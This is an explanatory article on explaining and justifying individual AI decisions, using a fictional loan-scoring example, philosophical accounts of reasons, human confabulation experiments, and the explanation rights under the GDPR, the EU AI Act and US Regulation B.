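# Explaining and justifying individual AI decisions: what is achievable and when

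## Explaining one decision rather than a whole model

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is a field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. A large part of it deals with single decisions. For example, someone may ask why a bank's software turned down a particular loan application, or why a hospital's software flagged a particular scan. Some people want to know what caused the output, while others want a *justification*, an account of why the decision was right by some norm, such as a law or a lending policy.

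Many automated decisions need no explanation, either because mistakes have minor consequences or because people have studied the problem well enough to trust the system. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the example of sorting mail by postcode. They argue that explanations are needed when the builders could not specify everything they wanted from the system. In lending, for example, a bank can specify "predict who will default" quite precisely, but "be fair" is too abstract to encode in full, so someone has to look at the reasons behind decisions to check that they are fair.

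### A refused loan

Consider a lender that scores applicants on three yes/no features: high income ($I$), high debt ($D$) and a postcode with many defaults ($P$). Each feature is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The lender is fictional, and so is its formula:

$$\text{score} = 50 + 20I - 15D - 10P - 15DP$$

The lender approves applicants who score 50 or more. The last term matters only when $D$ and $P$ are both 1, so the combination of high debt and a high-default postcode subtracts 15 points beyond what the two subtract separately. One applicant has a high income, high debt and an address in such a postcode. Their score is 50 + 20 − 15 − 10 − 15 = 30, so the lender refuses the loan.

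Three yes/no features allow only eight kinds of applicant, so the model's entire behaviour fits in a table.

| High income | High debt | High-default postcode | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 70 | approved |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 60 | approved |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 55 | approved |
| **1** | **1** | **1** | **30** | **refused** |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | approved |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 40 | refused |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 35 | refused |
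| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | refused |

Only the reader can see the formula and the table. The lender's staff have only a trained neural network that produces these scores, and the applicant has only a refusal letter.

### From input to output

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. The input enters as a list of numbers, here (1, 1, 1). Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total, often one that replaces negative totals with zero. The list a layer produces is its *activation*, the network's internal state at that point. The next layer does the same to that list, and the last layer produces the score. (A language model processes text in small pieces and has a separate activation for each position in the text at each layer.) The weights come from training, which starts with random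 values, then repeatedly runs the network on past loans whose outcomes the lender knows and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

The loan score needs very little of this machinery. One unit between input and output is enough, if it computes

$$h = \max(0,\; D + P - 1)$$

This unit outputs 1 when debt and postcode are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The output unit then computes $50 + 20I - 15D - 10P - 15h$. Anyone who inspected such a network could see directly how it produced the refusal.

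Trained networks are almost never this tidy. Training penalises wrong scores but mostly doesn't constrain how the calculation is divided among the units. The extra penalty for debt plus postcode may be spread over hundreds of units, each of which also responds to income. A second training run from different random weights can produce the same eight scores with different final weights. An engineer with full access could still write out every multiplication behind the score of 30. That record would be complete and correct but useless to the applicant, because after the first step none of its numbers has a label such as "debt" or "postcode".

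Secrecy is only part of the problem, because a lender that published every weight in its model would still not have given a reason for its decision. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) describes internal states made of "millions of interdependent values" and concludes that the resulting functions may well be too complex for humans to understand. Large language models have billions of weights.

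### Kinds of explanation

A *local* explanation accounts for one output on one input. A *global* explanation describes how the model behaves in general. A global explanation of the fictional lender's model would be that it approves people with high incomes unless they have both high debt and a high-default postcode, and approves everyone else only if they have neither. A local explanation would be that this applicant's debt and postcode together lowered their score by 40 points, while their income raised it by only 20.

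A local explanation can be correct for one case and still mislead anyone who applies it to another. Clearing the debt would raise this applicant's score by 30 points, but it would add only 15 for someone with the same income and debt in a different postcode. Mittelstadt and colleagues make this criticism of a popular family of methods that fit a simple model around a single decision. The simple model is accurate for very similar cases but often misleads beyond them, and the people who receive it seldom learn how similar a case has to be.

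A *post-hoc* explanation is produced after the decision, by a method or text separate from the computation that made it. The alternative is a model simple enough to read directly. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026), a study of credit scoring, classes logistic regression as readable, since it is a weighted sum passed through a fixed curve and a person with some training can follow it. If the lender ran the formula above, the formula would be both the model and the explanation. If the lender runs a network and a second program estimates how much each feature mattered, that estimate is post-hoc and can be wrong about the network.

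Readable models are a real option in lending. Górski notes that financial institutions often prefer simple algorithms that their own staff can work with. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that adds up a borrower's risk from separate subscales. The model earned a recognition award in a public challenge on explainable machine learning from FICO, the American credit-scoring company. It also came with shorter summaries for individual decisions, since even a model that an analyst can read is a lot to put in a letter. Because the model is readable, anyone can check those summaries against it. There is currently little choice with language models, since most of the explanation techniques in use on them are post-hoc, according to *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026).

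An explanation that is separate from the model's computation may not match it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects what the model did to reach its output. Suppose the letter of refusal reads "your existing debt is too high". Most applicants would accept that, and the debt did lower the score. But a person with the same income and debt in another postcode scores 55 and gets the loan, so the letter leaves out the postcode's part in the refusal. A letter that named the combination of debt and postcode would be faithful, but the applicant might well find it absurd.

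Jacovi and Goldberg regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences. Its readers have no reason to investigate further. The problem is acute for language models because, according to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), their training favours explanations that sound right over faithful ones. Faithfulness is also hard to measure, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring it as an open problem that researchers approach through proxies.

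### Four people ask about the same refusal

Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, argue that "explanation" has no agreed definition because different people need different explanations. Their main example is also a bank, and the fictional refusal supports their claim.

The applicant wants to know why they were refused and what they would have to change. The short answer is that debt and postcode together led to the refusal, and that without the debt the score would be 60. A comparison with somebody else does not help them. *Creation of User Friendly Datasets* (2019), a case study of loan denials, gives the example of telling a person that their profile resembled that of another refused applicant. An AI scientist can use that comparison to validate a model, but the applicant can do almost nothing with it.

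The lender wants to know whether the refusal is sound, and the comparison helps answer that. In a scenario from Arya and colleagues, a loan officer gains confidence in a recommendation by looking at how similar people's applications went, which is information the formula doesn't contain. The lender also has an interest that conflicts with the applicant's. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, point out that a lender may worry about applicants gaming a system they understand too well. Here an applicant who learned the role of the postcode could give a relative's address and score 55 without becoming any more likely to repay. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) observes that companies also use explanations to justify outputs to their customers. This gives companies some reason to care more about plausibility than about faithfulness.

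A regulator is more interested in how the lender treats applicants in general than in this one applicant. It wants to know whether the lender marks people down for where they live, and whether postcode stands in for race. One refusal is almost no evidence either way. The full table answers the first question by showing that a high-default postcode lowers the score by 10 points for people without high debt and by 25 for people with it. Answering the second requires data on who lives in those postcodes, which no explanation of the model contains, however faithful it is.

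The developer wants to know whether borrowers with high debt in those postcodes really default so much more often, or whether the extra 15-point penalty came from a handful of odd cases in the training data. Answering that requires the loan records and the model's error rates. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) reports the same range of concerns on a larger scale, drawing on interviews with 20 designers about 16 applications of machine learning and a collection of more than 50 questions that users ask. Some were like the applicant's, such as "why not a different result?" and "how could I get one?". Others concerned the system's performance or its data, and a description of the model's inner workings would not have answered them.

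### From printed rules to networks

The first programs that explained themselves could show the rules they used. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections, reasoned with if–then rules from medical experts. As its builders recall in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a 1984 chapter, its explanations grew out of a debugging command called RULE, which originally printed the rule in use as program code. The team saw that an English version would help doctors too, and RULE later became WHY, with a companion command called HOW.

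*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, first published in 1977) reproduces a session with MYCIN. The program prompts the doctor to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN lists three facts it has already established about the organism, then prints the rule it is trying: if the infection did not come from the hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on its scale) that the organism belongs to a certain family of bacteria. A second WHY shows what the program needs the family for, and HOW shows where an established fact came from. Making these explanations faithful took almost no extra work, because the program displayed the same rule that it ran. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) contrasts this with explanations that a programmer writes in advance, which no longer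 match the program if someone changes it and forgets to change the text.

Printed rules had their own limits. One MYCIN rule forbade the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. Clancey explained the reason in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983). The drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN had no record of either fact. A doctor could also read too much into an accurate trace of MYCIN's reasoning. The program might pursue one hypothesis before another, as a thoughtful colleague would, but often only because someone had typed in that rule first.

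Neural networks did not even have explicit rules to inspect. In 1991, Towell and Shavlik wrote in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* that determining why a trained network makes a particular decision is "all but impossible". Their method for extracting rules groups a unit's links by similar weight, discards the groups that never affect the result, and restates what is left as rules. Suppose a unit switches on only when its total input exceeds 10.9, and three of its inputs carry a weight of about 6.1 each while four others carry about 1.1 each. The four small inputs can never change the result, so the rule is that the unit switches on when at least two of the three large inputs are active. On a task of recognising stretches of DNA, this method reduced a network of 3,000 links to about a page of rules.

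The rules were at least as accurate on new examples as the networks, and in some earlier runs they were more accurate. That is useful to a biologist who wants reliable rules, but rules that make fewer errors than the network must disagree with it on some inputs, so they don't describe exactly what the network did. Towell and Shavlik had also built their networks from biologists' rules before training them, which gave the method an advantage. Its assumptions fail on a network that starts from random weights, as nearly all networks now do.

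## The difference between explaining a decision and justifying it

A doctor could learn from MYCIN's tetracycline rule why the program had left the drug out, but not whether leaving it out was right. Philosophers have long studied the same difference between explaining and justifying human actions. Their terms apply fairly well to AI, with one exception.

### Three kinds of reason

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes three things that people call reasons. A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of an act. A *motivating reason* is a consideration the person acted on because they thought it counted in favour of the act. An *explanatory reason* is anything that explains why they did it, including things they would never offer as grounds. For example, heavy traffic can explain why someone is late, even though they didn't choose to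 be late because of it.

The encyclopedia's main example is Othello, who kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes that she has been unfaithful. Nothing counts in favour of killing her. He acts on the ground of her infidelity, which never happened, and his belief in it explains the killing.

| Kind of reason | Question | Othello | The refused loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normative | What counts in favour of the act? | Nothing | High debt, if it makes default likelier |
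| Motivating | On what grounds did the agent act? | Desdemona's supposed infidelity | Disputed |
| Explanatory | Why did it happen? | He believed she was unfaithful | Debt and postcode together pulled the score below 50 |

A good act can have a bad motive. A tax on sugary drinks may reduce child obesity, which is a reason to have one, but the ministers who introduce it may do so because they own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. Someone who asks for "the reason for the tax" could mean either what justifies it or what motivated the ministers.

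A single normative reason seldom settles what to do. You may have a reason to tell a joke because it is funny and a reason not to because it will embarrass somebody. Philosophers call such reasons *pro tanto*, meaning that each counts to some extent but others can outweigh it. In a loan decision, high debt is a pro tanto reason to refuse and high income is one to grant the loan.

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, apply this part of philosophy to AI systems that learn from rewards. They point out that "why was this the right thing to do?" and "why does that count as a reason?" need different sorts of answer. A lender can answer the first by saying that the applicant had too much debt. Answering the second requires a view about what lending is for. Two loan officers could agree on every refusal and still disagree about why debt counts. One might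 think it counts because a failed loan harms the borrower, and the other because the lender owes it to savers to be careful with their money.

The exception is the motivating reason. A network's inputs and weights explain its output, but to have a motivating reason for a refusal, the network would need to treat something as counting in favour of refusing. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that it is unclear how a black-box model's internal states could amount to such an attitude. On this view, explainable AI methods give causal explanations, and people who mistake these for the system's reasons may expect too much of the system and rely on it too heavily. Graff disagrees with the philosopher John Zerilli, and with Kevin Baum and co-authors, who hold that these methods can reveal a system's reasons.

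### Definitions in machine learning and in law

Machine-learning researchers mostly distinguish explanation from justification in the same way as the philosophers. In a 2017 survey, Biran and Cotton wrote that "a justification explains why a decision is a good one", and that it may or may not do so by explaining how the system reached the decision. Knoks and Slavkovik quote the passage as typical of how AI researchers think. Mittelstadt and colleagues define explanation loosely, as the many ways of exchanging information about a phenomenon, here the workings of a model or the criteria behind a decision, so a decision does not have to be good to be explained. They add that an explanation of one decision is not evidence that the whole model is acceptable.

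Legal scholars link explanation and justification more closely. In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) use the legal scholar Gianclaudio Malgieri's definitions: an explanation identifies the main factors that led to a decision, and a justification sets out why the decision is right and just. They conclude that an explanation is part of a justification. Biran and Cotton had left that question open, and much of the disagreement described below depends on the answer.

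Wasserman Rozen and colleagues also draw on Frederick Schauer, another legal scholar, who observed that people who give a reason usually commit themselves to a rule broader than the case. A lender that refuses somebody "for high debt" implies that high debt will count against other applicants too. At the fictional lender it does, by at least 15 points. But the lender approves people with the same income and debt in other postcodes, so debt cannot be its whole rule.

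In their 2021 work on contesting algorithmic decisions, Henin and Le Métayer treat an explanation as a description that depends only on the system, whereas a justification depends on a norm outside it. A challenge also depends on such a norm, because the person bringing it argues that the decision breaks the norm. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, describes the procedure Henin and Le Métayer propose. The affected person suggests a different boundary between approvals and refusals, and someone tests it against the system's boundary.

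The refused applicant might suggest approving everyone with a high income. That rule differs from the lender's in only one of the table's four high-income rows, the applicant's own, so the applicant and lender would be arguing about whether people like the applicant repay. Buijsman objects that nobody knows where an opaque system's decision boundary lies, which makes it hard to show how the alternative differs or why anyone should prefer it.

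A thorough explanation of a decision can still fail to justify it. Kasirzadeh (2019), in *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI*, imagines a competent job applicant, Nora, whom an algorithm rejects. Kasirzadeh breaks her "why?" into five questions, about the features that caused the rejection, those that merely correlated with it, the statistical assumptions and the goal of the optimisation, the training data, and which of Nora's measurable features played a part. Suppose the company had set the algorithm to find people who would stay a long time, because replacing staff is expensive. Full answers to all five questions would show Nora how the algorithm came to predict that she would leave early, but not whether it is fair to hire on that basis.

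### A true reason for an unjustified refusal

Suppose the lender's written policy allows staff to refuse an applicant for high debt but forbids them from using the applicant's postcode. The refused applicant receives a letter with a single reason, "refused for high debt".

The stated reason, that the applicant has high debt, is true, and the policy allows staff to refuse a loan for it. The debt also affected the outcome, because the lender would have approved the loan without it.

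However, the formula without its postcode terms gives

$$50 + 20 - 15 = 55$$

which is an approval. Debt on its own does not bring this applicant below 50. The refusal also needed the 25 points that the postcode took off, and the policy forbids using them. The lender therefore cannot justify the refusal under its own policy, even though the letter contains no false statement. Debt was a pro tanto reason to refuse, and the letter presents it as a sufficient one.

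Another applicant has a low income, high debt and an address in the same postcode. Their score is 10, or 35 without the postcode terms, so the lender would refuse them either way. Without those terms, high debt lowers a low-income applicant's score from 50 to 35, so the same letter would give this person a permitted reason that is enough for a refusal. But the process still violates the policy because the lender used the postcode in the calculation, even though the outcome complies.

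Whether a justification should address the process behind a decision or its outcome is an open question. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) decline to choose between the two and expect the answer to vary with the context. They suggest that a lottery might be an acceptable way to hand out scarce vaccines in an emergency but a wrong way to decide who gets a kidney in ordinary circumstances.

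They also describe a hospital that treats the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak and then finds it has refused Black patients four times as often as White ones. The rule is still justified if the White patients really were sicker, but it may not be if the staff's measure of sickness misses illness in Black patients. The hospital could explain each refusal correctly in either case, so the explanations would not reveal which case it was in.

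### Why inspecting the model is not enough

These examples suggest a general argument, which has three premises.

1. To justify a decision is to show that it meets some norm.
2. Inspecting a model establishes facts about the model, namely what it computes from the inputs it received and what it would compute from others.
3. Facts of that kind do not settle which norm the decision has to meet.

Therefore, nobody can justify a decision by inspecting only the model. The first premise is close to a definition. Somebody could reject it by using "justify" to mean "persuade people that the decision was fine", but then a convincing lie would justify a decision. The second premise holds no matter how good inspection tools become.

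The argument depends mostly on the third premise. A second lender could run an exact copy of the first lender's network under a policy that permits the use of postcodes. Both networks would give the applicant 30, but the refusal would break the first lender's policy and comply with the second's. Since the networks are identical, the difference must lie outside them. Babic and colleagues say more generally that nobody can derive values from facts, and infer that the facts in a training set cannot determine which ethical principle should take priority.

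One way to resist is to build the norms into the system. *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (Yu and Lu, 2024) describes such a program for designers of self-driving cars. It holds a set of legal norms, links each to a principle, and ranks the principles. When two norms conflict, the program works out which arguments it accepts and can display the norms and principles behind the result.

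That is a real justification, and anybody who inspects the program can read it. But people supplied the norms and the ranking. In Yu and Lu's example, a driver takes priority over a pet dog after a crash, because the law protects citizens ahead of property. If software is driving and the dog is the only animal on board, the same norm would put the software ahead of the dog, which almost nobody would accept. The program can still apply the norm, but somebody outside the program has to recognize that the norm no longer makes sense.

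Knoks and Slavkovik say that "it maximised the reward" is not much of a justification for a system's decision. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and learns to collect as much reward as possible. Knoks and Slavkovik accept that this makes some actions better than others by the measure of the reward. But they discuss a deliberately odd example from earlier work, in which a program is unsure whether it should bake a cake for three people or kill them. In one version of its world, baking the cake earns 1 point, and in the other, killing them earns 3. If the reward defines what is right, killing the three people is right in the second world. Most readers will conclude that whoever wrote the reward made a mistake, and they have to apply a norm from outside the reward to reach that conclusion.

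Learning the norms from large numbers of people doesn't avoid the problem either. Babic and colleagues criticise the Moral Machine, an online project that collected people's preferences about whom a self-driving car should save. A survey can establish what most people think is right, but slavery was wrong even where nearly everyone supported it. Babic and colleagues can accept that there are moral facts, because their argument requires only that nobody can learn those facts from a dataset.

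Inspecting the model is still often necessary, because many norms, including the lender's policy, are about causes. To check whether a refusal complied with that policy, someone has to establish whether the postcode affected the score, and the refusal letter doesn't show this. Justifying a decision under such a policy therefore requires both a norm from outside the model and facts about the model.

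Other norms concern only results. Buijsman discusses several philosophers who take this approach, including Durán and Jongsma, who argue that doctors may trust a system's output if the process behind it is reliable. Maya Krishnan, who also takes this approach, argues that the distribution of outcomes is enough to detect discrimination. If they are right, a lender could use test results to justify its decisions without looking inside the network. It would still have to defend the outside norm it relied on, such as "use a procedure that is accurate and fair enough".

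### Whether a justification must name the real causes

Babic and colleagues argue that a justification need not describe what actually caused the decision. Their model is an American appeals court, where the judge normally accepts the facts that the trial court found and asks whether the trial judge made legal errors and gave sound reasons. The trial judge may be a former prosecutor who sympathizes with the police, and the appeals judge may suspect that this sympathy decided the case more than the argument in the written opinion did. In most appeals that makes no difference, since the court reviews the written reasons.

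They give a similar account of a judge who must decide whether "navigable waters" in an American statute includes wetlands. The quality of the interpretation depends on the evidence about rivers, shipping and the drafters' intentions, not on whether the judge likes wetlands.

On this view, methods that approximate a network after the fact are designed for the wrong task. They are meant to give the reasons behind the system's decision but usually fail to, and Babic and colleagues think people lose faith in a system when they learn that its explanations were false. A justification need not give the reasons the system acted on, so it does not matter that somebody wrote it afterwards. Babic and colleagues would require a justification for decisions about scarce goods such as medical care, but not for every prediction of a share-trading program. For many cases in between, they would provide one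 on request.

The opposing view is that a justification unconnected to the causes of a decision is a *rationalisation*, a stated reason that makes the decision look sensible but did not produce it. Kasirzadeh takes a version of this view on Nora's behalf, asking for an account that has a factual basis and is not merely coherent. If a justification required only a respectable case, very few decisions would lack one, because a skilled writer or a language model can produce such a case for a great many decisions, including the opposite of the one under review.

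Wasserman Rozen and colleagues add an argument based on what giving reasons does in law. People who know they will have to write down their reasons tend to decide more slowly and carefully, and they avoid decisions they could not defend. A neural network's decisions don't improve in this way, because its weights stay the same whether or not a second program will later write a letter explaining the result. A good explanation can still make people accept an authority, which Wasserman Rozen and colleagues consider dangerous when the explanation has no other benefit. In reply to a similar worry, Babic and colleagues argue that even a false justification puts something on record for others to challenge. They also think that writing one gives society a moment to stop and think, even if it does nothing for the machine.

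The loan can show where the two views part. Suppose that the applicant complains, and the lender trains a new network on the same records with the postcode column deleted. The new network cannot tell one postcode from another. If the old scores matched the records well, the new ones will be roughly their averages. Suppose also that a fraction $q$ of borrowers live in high-default postcodes, whatever their income and debt. Somebody with a high income and high debt then scores about

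$$55(1-q) + 30q = 55 - 25q$$

When half of all borrowers live in such postcodes, this comes to 42.5, and the new network refuses the applicant. It refuses them whenever $q$ is above one fifth. The lender can now write that a model with no access to postcodes would also have refused them.

This is a decent defence if the lender's reasons only have to be good ones, because it is based on how often people with that income and debt default. But it is a rationalisation if a justification has to include the real causes, since the first network refused the applicant over their postcode and a later network can't change that.

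The better answer depends on which norm applies. If the rule is that the lender should turn down people whose income and debt make default likely, it concerns results, and the new network is evidence that the refusal met it. A rule that no decision may use a postcode concerns causes, and the original refusal broke it. Babic and colleagues concede that an appeals court would care about evidence that the trial judge took a bribe, which fits this reading because the rule against bribes concerns what influenced the judge's decision.

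Knoks and Slavkovik distinguish an act that is right from a response that "gets things right". A person who gives money to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying has done both. Someone who gives the same sum because most doctors have brown eyes has done the right thing but has not responded well to the situation. For a loan applicant, it may be enough to know whether the refusal was right. A regulator has to consider future applicants too, because a lender that reaches acceptable results for forbidden reasons will eventually reach unacceptable ones.

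### People invent reasons too

Humans are not a very high standard to measure machines against. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it.

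Later experiments had people defend choices they had never made. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants noticed the switch at the time on about 13% of those trials. Including those who said later that they had noticed something raised the figure to at most 26%. The rest gave reasons for choosing the wrong face, and some cited details that only that face had, such as earrings. Psychologists call this effect *choice blindness*.

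Both experiments involved quick choices with nothing at stake, and in the first there was no good reason for the choice. A loan officer who works through a written policy may well explain a refusal more accurately. But the results show that people can give a sincere and fluent reason without knowing that it is false.

Several philosophers conclude that critics hold AI to a double standard. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argued that people expect a degree of transparency from algorithms that they have never had from each other. People accept a judge's account of a decision in terms of beliefs and aims, without asking for a record of neural activity, and Zerilli and colleagues thought a comparable level of detail should be enough for a machine. Buijsman reports a related argument by the philosopher Alex London about medicine,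 where doctors have often used effective treatments without knowing why they work. London argues that if an opaque system diagnoses more accurately, preferring explainable ones leaves some patients undiagnosed.

In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) applies the point to science. A critic had objected that nobody can guarantee an AI classifier uses only relevant features. Peters answers that nobody can guarantee this of a scientist either, since irrelevant features can sway people unconsciously, yet trust in scientists can still be rational.

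The comparison is fair but incomplete, because it leaves out what people do after they give a reason. According to *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, a person who gives a reason often then acts in line with it. A loan officer who says "we refuse people with this much debt" has some incentive to treat the next applicant the same way, and colleagues will notice any inconsistency. So even a partly invented reason can become more accurate after the officer gives it. An explanation that a separate program generates for a network has no such effect on the network. This argument is persuasive for people who decide many similar cases and have to answer for them. It is weaker for a single decision, because a later change in the officer's habits doesn't help the applicant who was already refused.

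The double-standard argument also has a logical gap. If people are bad at reporting their reasons, one could conclude that machines need not do better, or equally that important human decisions need more checks than they get. Courts already have some checks, such as appeals, partly because nobody trusts everything a judge says.

Buijsman answers the critics by their own standard, which is outcomes. An accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions if a person has the final say. In one experiment Buijsman cites, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time. They scored 53.9%, against 55.5% for people without advice, because they mostly stuck with their first answer when the system disagreed. In another, 181 professional recruiters did worse with a system that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, apparently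 because the better system made them less careful. Buijsman argues that good explanations would help people tell when to follow a system and when to overrule it, but admits that today's explanations mostly fail to do this. The evidence is therefore stronger against the claim that accuracy is enough than it is for any existing method of explanation.

Buijsman's second argument concerns mistakes. An applicant can correct a wrong figure for their debt without knowing the lender's reasoning, but to object that the lender combined correct figures badly, they need to know how it combined them. General facts about the system's purpose and error rates let people object to the system as a whole, but not to a mistake in one case.

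Since current methods cannot supply that account reliably, Buijsman recommends using opaque systems for a different task. In one example, a health insurer's software pays claims that it scores highly and sends the rest to an employee, who assesses them without seeing any AI output. Every rejection is therefore made by a person who can explain it. The fictional lender could likewise approve scores of 50 or more automatically and pass the other applications to a loan officer, with the score and postcode removed. The officer would see an applicant with a high income and high debt, and would have to decide under the policy whether the debt was too high. The officer's stated reasons might still be partly invented, as the shoppers' were, but the postcode could not be a hidden reason unless something else in the file revealed it.

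## What the law entitles an affected person to be told

The refused applicant will probably learn about the postcode only if a law requires the lender to mention it. Two European Union laws may require this. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data, and the AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk of their uses. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a program made the decision.

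| | GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 | Regulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | The organisation that controls the use of the data | The organisation that uses the AI system | The creditor |
| What triggers it | A request, after a solely automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects | A request, after a decision with such effects that relied on a listed high-risk system | Any refusal of credit, without a request |
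| What it must disclose | The logic involved, and the decision's significance and consequences | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The specific principal reasons, or the right to ask for them |
| What it asks for | Causes | Causes, including the human part | Causes |

None of the three requires the lender to show that the refusal was right.

### The GDPR and the €10 phone contract

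Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that seriously affect them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must let the applicant ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The lender therefore needs a justification for automating the decision, but Article 22 does not require it to justify the refusal.

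Under Article 15(1)(h), the applicant can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers and regulators disagreed about whether this meant a general description of the system or an account of the particular decision, according to the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center's *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a business manual commissioned by an Austrian ministry. The Court of Justice of the European Union largely answered the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

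A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that it had already told CK her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and that trade secrecy protected the rest. It lost in 2019 but disclosed nothing more, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. The information the agency had given CK also seemed to be false, because the score it sent her implied very good credit, while the actual assessment had led to the refusal.

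A second Austrian court appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to tell her. The expert's list included CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to give her a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

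The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and she must be able to tell from it which of her data the agency used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. But an organisation cannot refuse to explain because its system is complicated. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

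The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must give the causes of the decision. An argument that played no part in CK's score would not meet this requirement, even if it were a good justification for refusing her.

Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data wherever it would compromise a trade secret. The court held that the GDPR does not permit such a blanket rule. An organisation that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see, which may mean that CK never sees the formula.

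The agency owed CK an explanation even though it was the phone company that had turned her down. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court had ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily. In their legal opinion on the AI Act, *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) remark that this ruling removed much of the need for a separate right to explanation in the Act.

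The GDPR may change. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes them as still under negotiation, and usd's *Digital Omnibus on AI* forecasts an agreement in the first half of 2027.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 is most useful when a person makes the final decision. If a loan officer refuses an applicant after looking at a score, the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions may not apply, but Article 86 still does. The applicant can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. The duty to explain falls on the lender as the system's user, not on the company that built the software. Article 86 covers the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure. According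 to Wendehorst and Dorffner's summary, the list includes hiring, school admissions, public benefits and credit scoring, but not financial fraud detection.

Article 86 does not specify how much detail the lender must give. According to the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center manual, it covers the input data, the main reasons and their weight, roughly how the system works, and what the humans did. By its interpretation, "low", "medium" or "high" is a precise enough description of the system's contribution. The manual also recommends that businesses state the legal basis for the decision and how they made sure it was fair. This would provide part of a justification, but the manual presents it only as advice.

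According to the manual, the Act sets no direct penalty for ignoring Article 86, whereas a breach of the GDPR's access rules can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Nobody yet knows how this limit affects the overlap with the GDPR, so the manual advises businesses to answer requests under both laws.

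It is also uncertain whether Article 86 applies yet. Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main obligations for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. That delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* does not list it among the exceptions. Read literally, the timetable means Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026.

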